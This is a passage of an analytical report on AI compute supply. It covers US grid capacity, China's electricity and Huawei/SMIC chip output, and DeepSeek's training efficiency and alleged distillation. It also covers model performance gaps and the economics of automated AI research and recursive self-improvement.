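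Critics of these projections argue that the grid has plenty of spare capacity in all but a few hours a year. Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that the existing US system could supply 76 GW of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.25 percent of their yearly use. A data centre could do this by running on batteries or pausing some of its work on the hottest afternoons. The estimate is a good answer to fears of a national shortage but a weaker one to concerns about delays at particular sites, because it does not account for limits on local power lines. Under a similar arrangement in Batch Zero, customers may be able to connect earlier if they let ERCOT reduce their supply when local lines are full.

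The price of keeping power stations available has risen more clearly than the risk of a power shortage. PJM's auctions set it at $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 and $333 for the year starting in June 2027, where a cap stopped it from going higher. For a 1 GW site, the new price comes to about $122 million a year. That is roughly 3 percent of the $4 billion that the site's chips lose in value in the earlier example, so it would hardly slow the company down.

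Households pay for the same capacity through their bills, and they have no AI revenue to cover it. Abbott has told regulators to make data centres pay for all the infrastructure they need and to keep those costs off residential bills. If that fails, expensive electricity could delay AI companies more by making voters want construction to stop than by raising the companies' own costs.

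## Chinese AI with plentiful electricity and scarce chips

China is short of chips rather than electricity. According to UA.News, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said in October 2026 that American data centres struggle to connect to the grid, while China lacks computing power and chips.

### What China's power stations can supply

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, as Yew and Wen (2026) report in *China’s electricity advantage in the AI race*. That is an average output of 1,210 GW, about a third of the world's total and 2.4 times as much as the United States generated. China added more than three times France's total generating capacity that year. The government plans to add another 1,500 GW between 2026 and 2030, two-thirds of it renewable.

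Those capacity figures overstate the usable supply. Capacity is the most that a power station can produce at any moment, and a solar farm reaches it only around noon on clear days. If the 1,000 GW of planned renewables were all wind and solar and produced 20 percent of capacity on average, it would supply an average of 200 GW, and very little on a windless night. A data centre needs about as much power at night as during the day, so batteries or other power stations have to fill the gap. In China that usually means coal, which supplies about 70 percent of data centres' electricity, according to an International Energy Agency estimate cited in *The Race to Power AI* (2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review.

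Even 200 GW is a lot compared with what AI needs. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that Chinese computing centres used about 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, or 1.6 percent of the country's electricity. It cites official projections of around 800 billion in 2030. That increase, from an average of 19 GW to 91 GW, would take little more than a third of what the new wind and solar might produce. The small share also suggests that China isn't building its power stations mainly to compete in AI. Most of the electricity will go to factories, homes and transport.

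### Eastern Data, Western Computing

Most of China's internet users live in the east, while land and electricity are cheaper in the west. In May 2021 the government outlined the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" policy, under which work that can tolerate a delay, including model training and data storage, goes west, while services that have to respond at once stay near their users. Building and running a data centre in the west costs 50 to 70 percent as much as in the east, according to Beijing Review.

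The grid also moves power in the other direction. Li reports that by July 2026 China had 43 ultra-high-voltage lines in service and its regions could exchange more than 380 GW. In August, two cities in Inner Mongolia signed 13 computing projects worth $20.3 billion with companies including ByteDance's cloud business.

Many state-backed centres nevertheless stood underused in 2024 and early 2025. Local governments had often built them to attract investment, before finding any customers. Sites in western China are poorly placed to serve eastern users who want quick answers, and a centre with a few thousand chips of different makes can't easily use them together for a large training run. Chips could be scarce while centres sat idle because developers wanted large, well-connected clusters of good chips, which most of the idle centres did not have.

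### Many weak chips instead of a few strong ones

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. The closest Nvidia product, the GB200 NVL72, links 72 chips in one rack.

An Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 2,500 trillion for each chip in the Nvidia rack. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the Huawei system draws about 560 kilowatts and the Nvidia system 145, including networking. Dividing power by speed gives the energy for one operation:

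Huawei: 560,000 watts ÷ (3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations a second) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻¹² joules

Nvidia: 145,000 watts ÷ (1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations a second) ≈ 0.8 × 10⁻¹² joules

| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit operations a second | 300 quadrillion | 180 quadrillion |
| Memory | 49 terabytes | 14 terabytes |
| Memory speed, per second | 1,230 terabytes | 576 terabytes |
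| Power | 560 kilowatts | 145 kilowatts |
| Energy per operation (trillionths of a joule) | 1.9 | 0.8 |

The Huawei system is 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's but uses 3.9 times as much power, so each operation takes 2.3 times as much energy. Counting only the 120 kilowatts that the Nvidia rack itself draws, the energy ratio would be 2.8. The difference comes partly from older manufacturing and partly from the optical links between Huawei's racks, since Nvidia can use copper wires within a single rack. Memory speed often matters more for running finished models, and Huawei's disadvantage there is smaller, at about 1.8 times as much energy for each byte read.

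The extra electricity is affordable. Matching the speed of one Nvidia rack takes about 231 of the Huawei chips, which together draw about 190 kilowatts more than the rack. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a price that many American companies would accept, the extra electricity costs about $100,000 a year, or $500,000 over five years. The chips would cost $4.6 million at $20,000 each, the price that Epoch AI assumes for a newer Huawei model. Five years of extra electricity therefore costs about 11 percent as much as the chips.

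However, the method needs 3.2 Huawei chips to replace each Nvidia chip, and China is short of chips. Cheap electricity makes it reasonable to run weak chips, but it does not help China produce them.

Larger systems also have weaker connections. Huawei planned to ship a system with 8,192 chips at the end of 2026. In the CloudMatrix, all the chips can communicate with each other at full speed at the same time, but Epoch AI explains that Huawei can't maintain this among thousands of chips. Data crossing the new system passes through shared links that may be congested. Engineers can reduce the congestion by keeping the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips, if the model allows it. Huawei has not published measurements that would show how well this works.

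Huawei's software is another handicap. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, though they can use Chinese ones at extra cost.

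### SMIC and the processor supply

Huawei depends on SMIC, the only Chinese company that mass-produces processors in the 7 nm class. Export controls keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, so SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a longer wavelength. SMIC prints finer circuits with them by splitting the pattern for one layer across several exposures. Each extra exposure takes time and has to line up with the earlier ones, which raises costs and the risk of defects.

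SMIC's newest process, N+3, is better than many people expected. It packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, but without the performance or energy efficiency of modern processes, according to *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (Shilov, 2026). Epoch AI puts its density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half that of the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips.

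SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of chips that work. *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that about one in five of the chips SMIC made for the designer Cambricon met its target. Morgan Stanley expected a 30 percent yield for AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, which relies on an extract posted on social media. TechInsights analysts who took apart a phone processor made with N+3 also expected low yields on large AI chips (*Can China even build data center AI chips?*, 2026).

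A phone chip is a poor guide because yield falls quickly with size. If defects are spread evenly and 70 percent of phone chips of 137 square millimetres work, the share of larger dies that work is:

yield = 0.70^(area ÷ 137)

For a die of 800 square millimetres, about the largest that chipmakers can print, this formula gives a yield, or usable share of each wafer, of 12 percent. Huawei cut the size of its processor dies from about 665 square millimetres in the Ascend 910C to about 400 in the Ascend 950, its 2026 model. By the same formula, that raises the yield from 18 to 35 percent.

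Estimates of SMIC's capacity vary widely. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts it at 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls these figures conservative. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) put the output of all Chinese chipmakers at fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers in February 2026, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. The two sources may define "advanced" differently.

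Huawei probably has enough wafers on either estimate. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres, and 42 work if the yield is 30 percent. An Ascend 950 needs two dies, so making 1.5 million a year would take about 6,000 wafers a month. But if the lower estimate is right, that is at least 30 percent of the national supply, and Huawei also needs wafers for its phone processors. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider this capacity a more immediate constraint than the quality of Chinese designs. They may well be right about the smaller designers, which have less influence over SMIC than Huawei does.

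SMIC used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, but its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said that most of the new demand was for supporting chips, such as those that manage power, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. The high figure is therefore weak evidence of a shortage of processors. Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* reports a more relevant forecast from Zhao, who later said that the industry expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until at least mid-2028, and that computing chips may stay scarce after that.

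Chinese chipmakers have bought machines they could use to expand. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington group, counts 343 advanced DUV machines imported since 2012, more than half of them in 2024 and 2025, after the Dutch government had restricted better models. Tom's Hardware, in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, finds the total plausible but questions some of the group's other figures. The group wants to ban further sales, so it has a reason to stress how much these machines can do. Some of the machines also make memory or simpler chips, and moving them to processors would reduce that production.

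### CXMT and the memory supply

High-bandwidth memory is harder to get. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun producing HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its HBM3 output is usable, Hindustan Times reports. Lack of money is not holding CXMT back. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.8 billion, seven times as much as a year earlier, according to Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*.

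Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and traces where their memory comes from:

| Chips | Source of memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese |
| 430,000 | Foreign HBM stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Only 16 percent of the chips use Chinese HBM. Half of the chips have no HBM, so Huawei sells these for the early stage of answering a request, when the model processes the user's text and memory speed matters less. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its smuggling figures are highly speculative because it infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors.

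### How far behind

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips for 2026 together have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips have as much as 23 million H100s, so Huawei's total is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times as large. In 2028, Nvidia has only 11 times as much HBM but gets nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is still about 100 times as large. The main constraint on Huawei therefore shifts from the amount of memory to the quality of its processors. The estimates of Huawei's output are upper limits, because Epoch AI assumes that SMIC and the packaging companies can keep up with the memory supply.

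Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's in performance until at least 2030. Huawei's best Ascend chip of 2026 has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, though similar memory speed. The first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024, is due in late 2028. The performance ratio can grow even if the lag in years stays the same. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 on 4-bit numbers, and its Rubin chip is 17.5 times as fast.

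Other estimates of the lag are similar or longer. *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026*, from the Central European research institute CEIAS, puts SMIC three to five years behind TSMC, and CXMT three to four years behind the leading memory makers. Chinese executives at an industry conference in March 2026 put the lag in data-centre chips at five to ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip industry leaders admit the country lags five to ten years*. They were discussing investment, so they had a reason to overstate the lag, but a long lag also reflects badly on their own companies.

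Forecasts of Chinese output have sometimes been too low, however. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* described 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made that many, though largely from foreign parts. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. That would be enough for 800,000 two-die chips, about half the number Epoch AI now expects. Global Times' *China's chip push gains momentum* reports that Huawei has also moved up its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027.

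As with the UBS forecast, a rising market share need not mean more computing power, although forecasts of share sound more optimistic. The research firm TrendForce expected Chinese companies to supply half of China's AI chips in 2026, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. In the first half of the year, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China, while Nvidia shipped 678,000, 44 percent fewer than it had a year earlier.

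### The Sugon 8000 cluster

The Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou is, according to Li, China's first fully homegrown cluster of 100,000 AI processors. By late August 2026 it had been running for more than a month. Li writes that it could meet 5 to 10 percent of China's demand for AI output if it were used only to run finished models.

A reporter for a state newspaper visited the hall, but the visit does not confirm how fast the processors are or where their parts came from. No outside test seems to exist. One would be useful, because analysts who took apart the Ascend 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

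The hall reportedly covers about 2,000 square metres. 100,000 chips would fill about 1,390 of Nvidia's racks, leaving 1.4 square metres for each rack, including aisles. Sugon must therefore either pack its processors more tightly, which is possible because it cools them in liquid, or use smaller and probably weaker ones. If each processor is as fast as an Ascend 950, the cluster has the computing power of about 50,000 H100s, half of what Colossus had in September 2024.

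### The "electron gap"

OpenAI has warned that the United States cannot keep its lead in AI if an "electron gap" with China persists, and complained that a "regulatory chokehold" prevents new power stations. Elon Musk predicted that China would far exceed the rest of the world in computing power, partly because of its electricity. Both want to build enormous American data centres quickly and would benefit from faster permits. Li's article makes the same argument from the Chinese side, where it reflects well on the state's management of the grid.

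Their electricity figures are sound but don't show that electricity limits Chinese AI. At the CloudMatrix's efficiency, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would draw about 1.6 GW, or about 2 GW with cooling, which is less than 0.2 percent of what China generates. Doubling China's electricity supply would not increase the number of chips Huawei makes. The United States generates less than half as much electricity as China but has about 16 times as much computing power for AI training, according to an Institute for Progress estimate reported by ServerNews.

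New American limits on renting chips abroad could delay Chinese AI models. Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was due in November 2026 but could slip into 2027 because of the limits, according to a source cited in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. A person familiar with Moonshot said that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to over a year if it lost all its foreign computing power. Domestic electricity cannot replace that computing power without domestic chips to use it.

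Semafor's *China demonstrates ability to overcome AI compute shortage* takes the opposite view, citing strong Chinese models, abundant energy and a 2,850 percent rise in chipmakers' profits in the first half of 2026. But profits also rise when buyers are desperate, as they did at SK Hynix. Semafor also mentions a report that a Chinese state-backed company has begun mass-producing lithography machines. That would matter much more if the machines can print advanced processors at a good yield.

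The electron gap is more convincing as a warning about 2030. In a deliberately optimistic case, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s that year. Those chips would need 29 to 43 GW if they were as efficient as the CloudMatrix, including an extra 30 percent for cooling and losses. Newer designs should need less. China plans to add an average of 300 GW of capacity a year, so it could probably power the chips as fast as Huawei delivered them, while American companies might have to wait for transmission lines.

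## Whether better software can replace missing hardware: DeepSeek and automated AI research

A developer short of chips can also try to write software that needs fewer of them. DeepSeek, an offshoot of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, became the best-known example when it released its V3 model in December 2024 and its R1 model in January 2025. If better software can replace chips on a large scale, factories, power lines and export controls matter much less to the pace of AI.

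### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s and performed no better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

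Most of the saving came from a design called a mixture of experts. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for every token, or piece of text. V3 contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens:

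6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3, and its training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing each model's training FLOP by its GPU-hours shows that both companies got roughly 330 to 340 trillion useful operations per second from each chip. DeepSeek therefore saved chips mainly by designing a model that needs less arithmetic, rather than by getting more work out of each chip.

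Keeping an H800 as busy as Meta kept an H100 was still difficult, because a mixture of experts requires chips to exchange data constantly. Four other design choices helped with this or saved memory:

- **Load balancing.** Experts sit on different chips. If too many tokens go to one expert, its chip falls behind and the others wait. After each training step, DeepSeek slightly lowered the chance of choosing overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. The usual method adds a penalty to the training goal, which can make the model worse.
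- **Eight-bit numbers.** The chip handles 8-bit numbers up to twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and they take up half the memory. They also cause larger rounding errors, so DeepSeek kept more precise numbers for the sensitive steps.
- **Overlapping work.** DeepSeek scheduled the training so that chips calculate with one batch of data while another is in transit. This hides much of the delay from slow links.
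- **Compressed notes.** A language model stores information about every token it has already read. V3 stores a compressed version and expands it when needed, which saves memory when people use the model.

Some people doubted DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million GPU-hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checks it against standard formulas, which predict about 2.5 million for a model of this design. The agreement shows that the total can be explained without a secret breakthrough or hidden chips, though it can't prove that DeepSeek reported its hours honestly.

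### What the $5.6 million left out

The widely quoted training cost of V3, $5.576 million, is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. It covers only the official training run, and DeepSeek's report explicitly excludes earlier research and test runs on designs, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries, and it is based on renting the chips rather than buying them. Buying 2,048 chips at $34,000 each, the launch price of an H100, would cost about $70 million.

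The experiments left out of the $5.6 million figure may have cost much more than the final training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs, and that the share at Chinese companies is similar. At that ratio, the computing behind V3 would have cost about $56 million. This is still cheap by American standards, but some commentators compared the $5.6 million for one run with an American company's whole budget, which covers years of research.

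R1 added the ability to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek started from V3's base model and used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A first version, R1-Zero, solved problems well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning. It next trained the model on a selection of the model's best answers and on other kinds of text, then used a second round of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and less harmful.

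When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek reported that these steps took 147,000 H800 GPU hours, which would cost $294,000 at the same rental rate. That is about 5 percent of the hours used to train V3, the model R1 was built on.

### DeepSeek's V4 models

DeepSeek released preview versions of its V4 models in April 2026. The larger one, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). By the formula above, its initial training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3 but only a quarter of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier. DeepSeek's savings therefore did not reduce its demand for compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes the company's chief executive as saying in 2024 that money had never been its problem and that "bans on shipments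 of advanced chips are the problem".

V4 also uses less memory, the component Chinese chipmakers find hardest to get. For a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the arithmetic per token that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, needed, and 10 percent of the memory for stored notes on the text. Some of its layers merge the notes on several neighbouring tokens into one, then use only the most relevant merged notes. Other layers merge the notes on many more tokens at a time and use all the results. The savings are largest for long documents and long programming tasks, and much smaller for short questions.

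### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek openly distils its own models. It used an R1-series model to train V3 to check its own reasoning. For V4, it trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. In this last stage, the single model writes an answer, and training shifts its choice of each token towards the specialist's.

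American companies allege that DeepSeek has distilled their models too. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of this, but did not publish the evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 150,000 of these to DeepSeek. DeepSeek has acknowledged that the web pages it trained on contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but has said it did not include them on purpose.

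Outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's counts, and even correct counts wouldn't show how much DeepSeek gained. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek collected 300 million tokens, about 0.001 percent of V4-Pro's training text. But R1 shows that a few thousand good examples can change how a model reasons, so even a small collection could have mattered.

Graylin finds it hard to believe that most Chinese progress comes from copying. Researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers, and he says most laboratories distil each other's models, including American ones. This shows that Chinese companies could have made these advances themselves, but not that they did. The stronger argument against the allegation is that distillation might explain some of DeepSeek's test scores but not how few GPU-hours V3 took for a model of its size. Claude's answers don't reveal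 how to balance the load between experts or compress a model's notes.

If distillation did contribute, DeepSeek is a weaker example of software replacing hardware, because someone first had to train the stronger model on many more chips.

### How far Chinese models trail

DeepSeek, Graylin, Epoch AI and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have all estimated the gap between the leading models. Their results range from two months to eight, mostly because they count different things:

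| Estimate | Gap | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, using DeepSeek's results | About 2 months | V4-Pro on tests that DeepSeek chose |
| Graylin | 2 to 3 months | Leading models, with no stated method |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | 3 to 6 months | V4-Pro on reasoning tests |
| Epoch AI, open models | 4 months on average since January 2026 | The best models anyone can download against the best closed ones, from any country |
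| Epoch AI, by country | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 | Chinese and American models on an index of many tests |
| CAISI, using its own results | About 8 months | V4-Pro on nine tests in five fields, some of them never published |

CAISI found that V4-Pro came close to American models on well-known public tests but fell further behind on an unpublished one. On one public set of competition mathematics problems, it scored 97 percent, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 92 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On the unpublished test, which involved rewriting programs in another language, V4-Pro scored 44 percent, Opus 4.6 60 and GPT-5.5 78. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to the public tests, or those tests may have become too easy to separate the best models.

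CAISI belongs to one of the two rival governments, so its results call for some caution. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one public test to check that it was running the model properly. Its estimate is better evidence of general ability than DeepSeek's own, which may still be a fair guide to performance on the kinds of problem DeepSeek tested.

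Other measures of the gap cannot be converted into months. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found a gap of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the index, also gives ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In March 2026 Anthropic had a rating of 1,503 and Alibaba 1,449. If these work like chess ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58 percent of the time. Many people's questions are easy enough for either model, so the votes may not reflect large differences on hard tasks.

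The estimated gap also depends on how it is calculated, because companies release models at irregular intervals. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three methods. Suppose American models score 150 in January and 156 in July, and a Chinese model scores 153 in October. The Chinese model is nine months behind if we count from the January model, which it beats, and three months behind if we count from the July model, which beats it. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 153 in April, which gives a gap of six months. All three methods use release dates, so they miss any better model that a company has not yet released.

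### Yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency

DeepSeek is one case of a general trend. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute, but they disagree about how fast. Cunningham and colleagues collect the main estimates, by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), Ho and colleagues (2024), Whitfill and colleagues (2025) and Ho (2026). The last column below shows what each rate would do to a training run that needs 100 units of compute today:

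| Study | What it covers | Gain per year | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Initial training | 1.5-fold | 30 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models | Initial training | 2.5-fold | 6.4 |
| Ho and colleagues | Initial training | 3-fold | 3.7 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Whole development process | 3.5-fold | 2.3 |
| Ho | Whole development process | 10-fold | 0.1 |

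The estimates disagree partly because some cover only initial training. These leave out the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, and much recent progress has come from such later stages. Researchers also usually measure algorithmic progress indirectly, by working out how much of the improvement in models is explained by extra compute and crediting the rest to algorithms. That remainder includes the effect of better training data, which some researchers think accounts for most of it. It also includes any errors in the compute figures. These errors have probably grown, because companies have published little about their training runs since 2024.

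Even a threefold annual gain in efficiency reduces the compute needed for a fixed level of performance 27-fold over the three years or so that it takes to build a chip factory. A company can therefore match the best models of 2023 with very few chips, but it can't stay at the frontier that way, because rivals with more chips can use the same improvements. American laboratories, for example, can use the methods DeepSeek has published.

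A crude calculation suggests that software has made up for part of China's compute shortage. If efficiency triples every year and the largest training runs grow fivefold, leading developers gain the equivalent of 15 times as much compute a year. The United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI training as China, so on compute alone Chinese models should be about a year behind, but the estimated gaps are shorter. Good engineering and distillation could explain the difference. It could also be that more companies share American compute, which leaves DeepSeek's largest rival with less than the national total suggests.

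### Why better algorithms may need more compute

These calculations treat algorithms and compute as independent, but they may not be. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress had been faster for large models than for small ones, because some improvements help little until a model is big. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the point with two formulas, in which C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

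C = A × T

C = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If A and T both start at 100, C is 10,000 under either formula. If researchers then double A and nobody adds chips, C rises to 20,000 under the first formula but stays at 10,000 under the second until T grows too. If A and T both double, C is 40,000 under either formula, so it is hard to tell the formulas apart using past data from a period when A and T were both growing.

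The second formula is deliberately extreme. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest, more hopefully, that researchers found algorithms suited to large models because they were building large models. If chips became scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for improvements that don't need more compute. DeepSeek's work on memory and slow links fits this explanation.

Finding an improvement can also require compute. If a method helps only large models, researchers have to run a large experiment to discover that it works, and the experiments they need grow as frontier models get larger.

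### Replacing experiments with AI researchers

AI systems now do some of the research that improves AI, and could eventually supply far more of this labour than people can. How much that would speed up progress on a fixed number of chips depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort F as a function of research compute K and labour L, with γ as the weight on compute:

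F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose that γ is 0.5 and that K and L both start at 1, which makes F equal to 1. AI then increases labour 100-fold, while compute stays the same:

With σ = 2: F = (0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √100)² = 5.5² ≈ 30

With σ = 0.5: F = 1 ÷ (0.5/1 + 0.5/100) = 1 ÷ 0.505 ≈ 1.98

In the first case, research effort grows 30-fold, perhaps because the extra researchers design better experiments and waste fewer of them. In the second, it doesn't quite double, and even unlimited labour could at most double it, because there aren't enough chips to test ideas as fast as they are produced.

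Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in that time. If a company responds to a 1 percent fall in the price of compute relative to pay by using 2 percent more compute per employee, σ is 2. Their main estimate was 2.58, which would make labour a very good substitute for compute.

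They then repeated the calculation, this time using as the input the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. If a company has ten times as much research compute but its largest model also needs ten times as much, that number stays the same. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

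So the same 27 yearly observations support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need operations or frontier-sized experiments. The data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu had to guess many salaries and assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training. The later estimate for OpenAI implies that it used about nine times as much for research as for training. An error in this ratio could badly distort the second result if the true ratio changed over the years, though it would do no harm if the ratio stayed constant. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

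AI researchers may also get better at using experiments on small models to predict how large ones will behave. If an experiment a thousandth of the usual size is equally informative, the same chips can run a thousand times as many experiments. The supply of chips would then limit experiments less, except when testing improvements that appear only at full size.

### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research. Its *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test in which an AI system must reproduce a published paper's results using the code and data behind it. Systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and nearly always 15 months later. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

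Cunningham and colleagues cite further figures from Anthropic. Its engineers added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. In April 2026, the model Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than people 64 percent of the time when deciding what to do next in a research project, while models from 2025 had only matched people.

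None of these figures measures how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. More lines of code need not mean more discoveries, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Anthropic says checking code has become the slow step now that writing it is fast. If writing code takes 60 percent of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project still takes 46 percent of its original time, so it goes only 2.2 times as fast.

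AI systems that do research also need chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips running these models are not available for experiments, so automated research can make a chip shortage worse before it brings any relief.

Anthropic thinks a shortage of energy or chips is unlikely to stall progress, because the trend shows no sign of flattening, according to The Decoder. But the trend is weak evidence about what would happen in a shortage, because it comes from years in which the world's AI computing power grew at least 2.5-fold annually.

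### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Better AI could speed up research, which would lead to even better AI and still faster research. People often call this recursive self-improvement, but two researchers who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* say in a 2026 post for METR, a group that tests AI models, that rival definitions have caused a lot of confusion. Cunningham and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether progress would accelerate by itself if the number of people and chips stopped growing.

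They multiply three quantities. If the product is more than 1, progress accelerates:

return on research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1

They set the return on research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, on which tripling efficiency adds about 7 points and the last quantity equals 6.5. Progress then accelerates if one more point of capability raises research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent.

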